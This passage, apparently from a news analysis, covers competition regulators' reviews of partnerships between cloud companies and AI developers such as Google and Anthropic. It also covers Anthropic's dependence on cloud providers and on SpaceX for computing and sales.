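Regulators examined similar ties before SpaceX entered the market. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Google's with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing, make it harder to switch suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. In November 2024, Britain's competition authority had decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. Both reviews came before Google's latest terms for funding Anthropic and Anthropic's rental of computing from SpaceX.

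The older cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) can affect both Anthropic's computing and its sales. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. SpaceX can affect only the computing, but a single shareholder, Musk, can decide whether to withdraw it.
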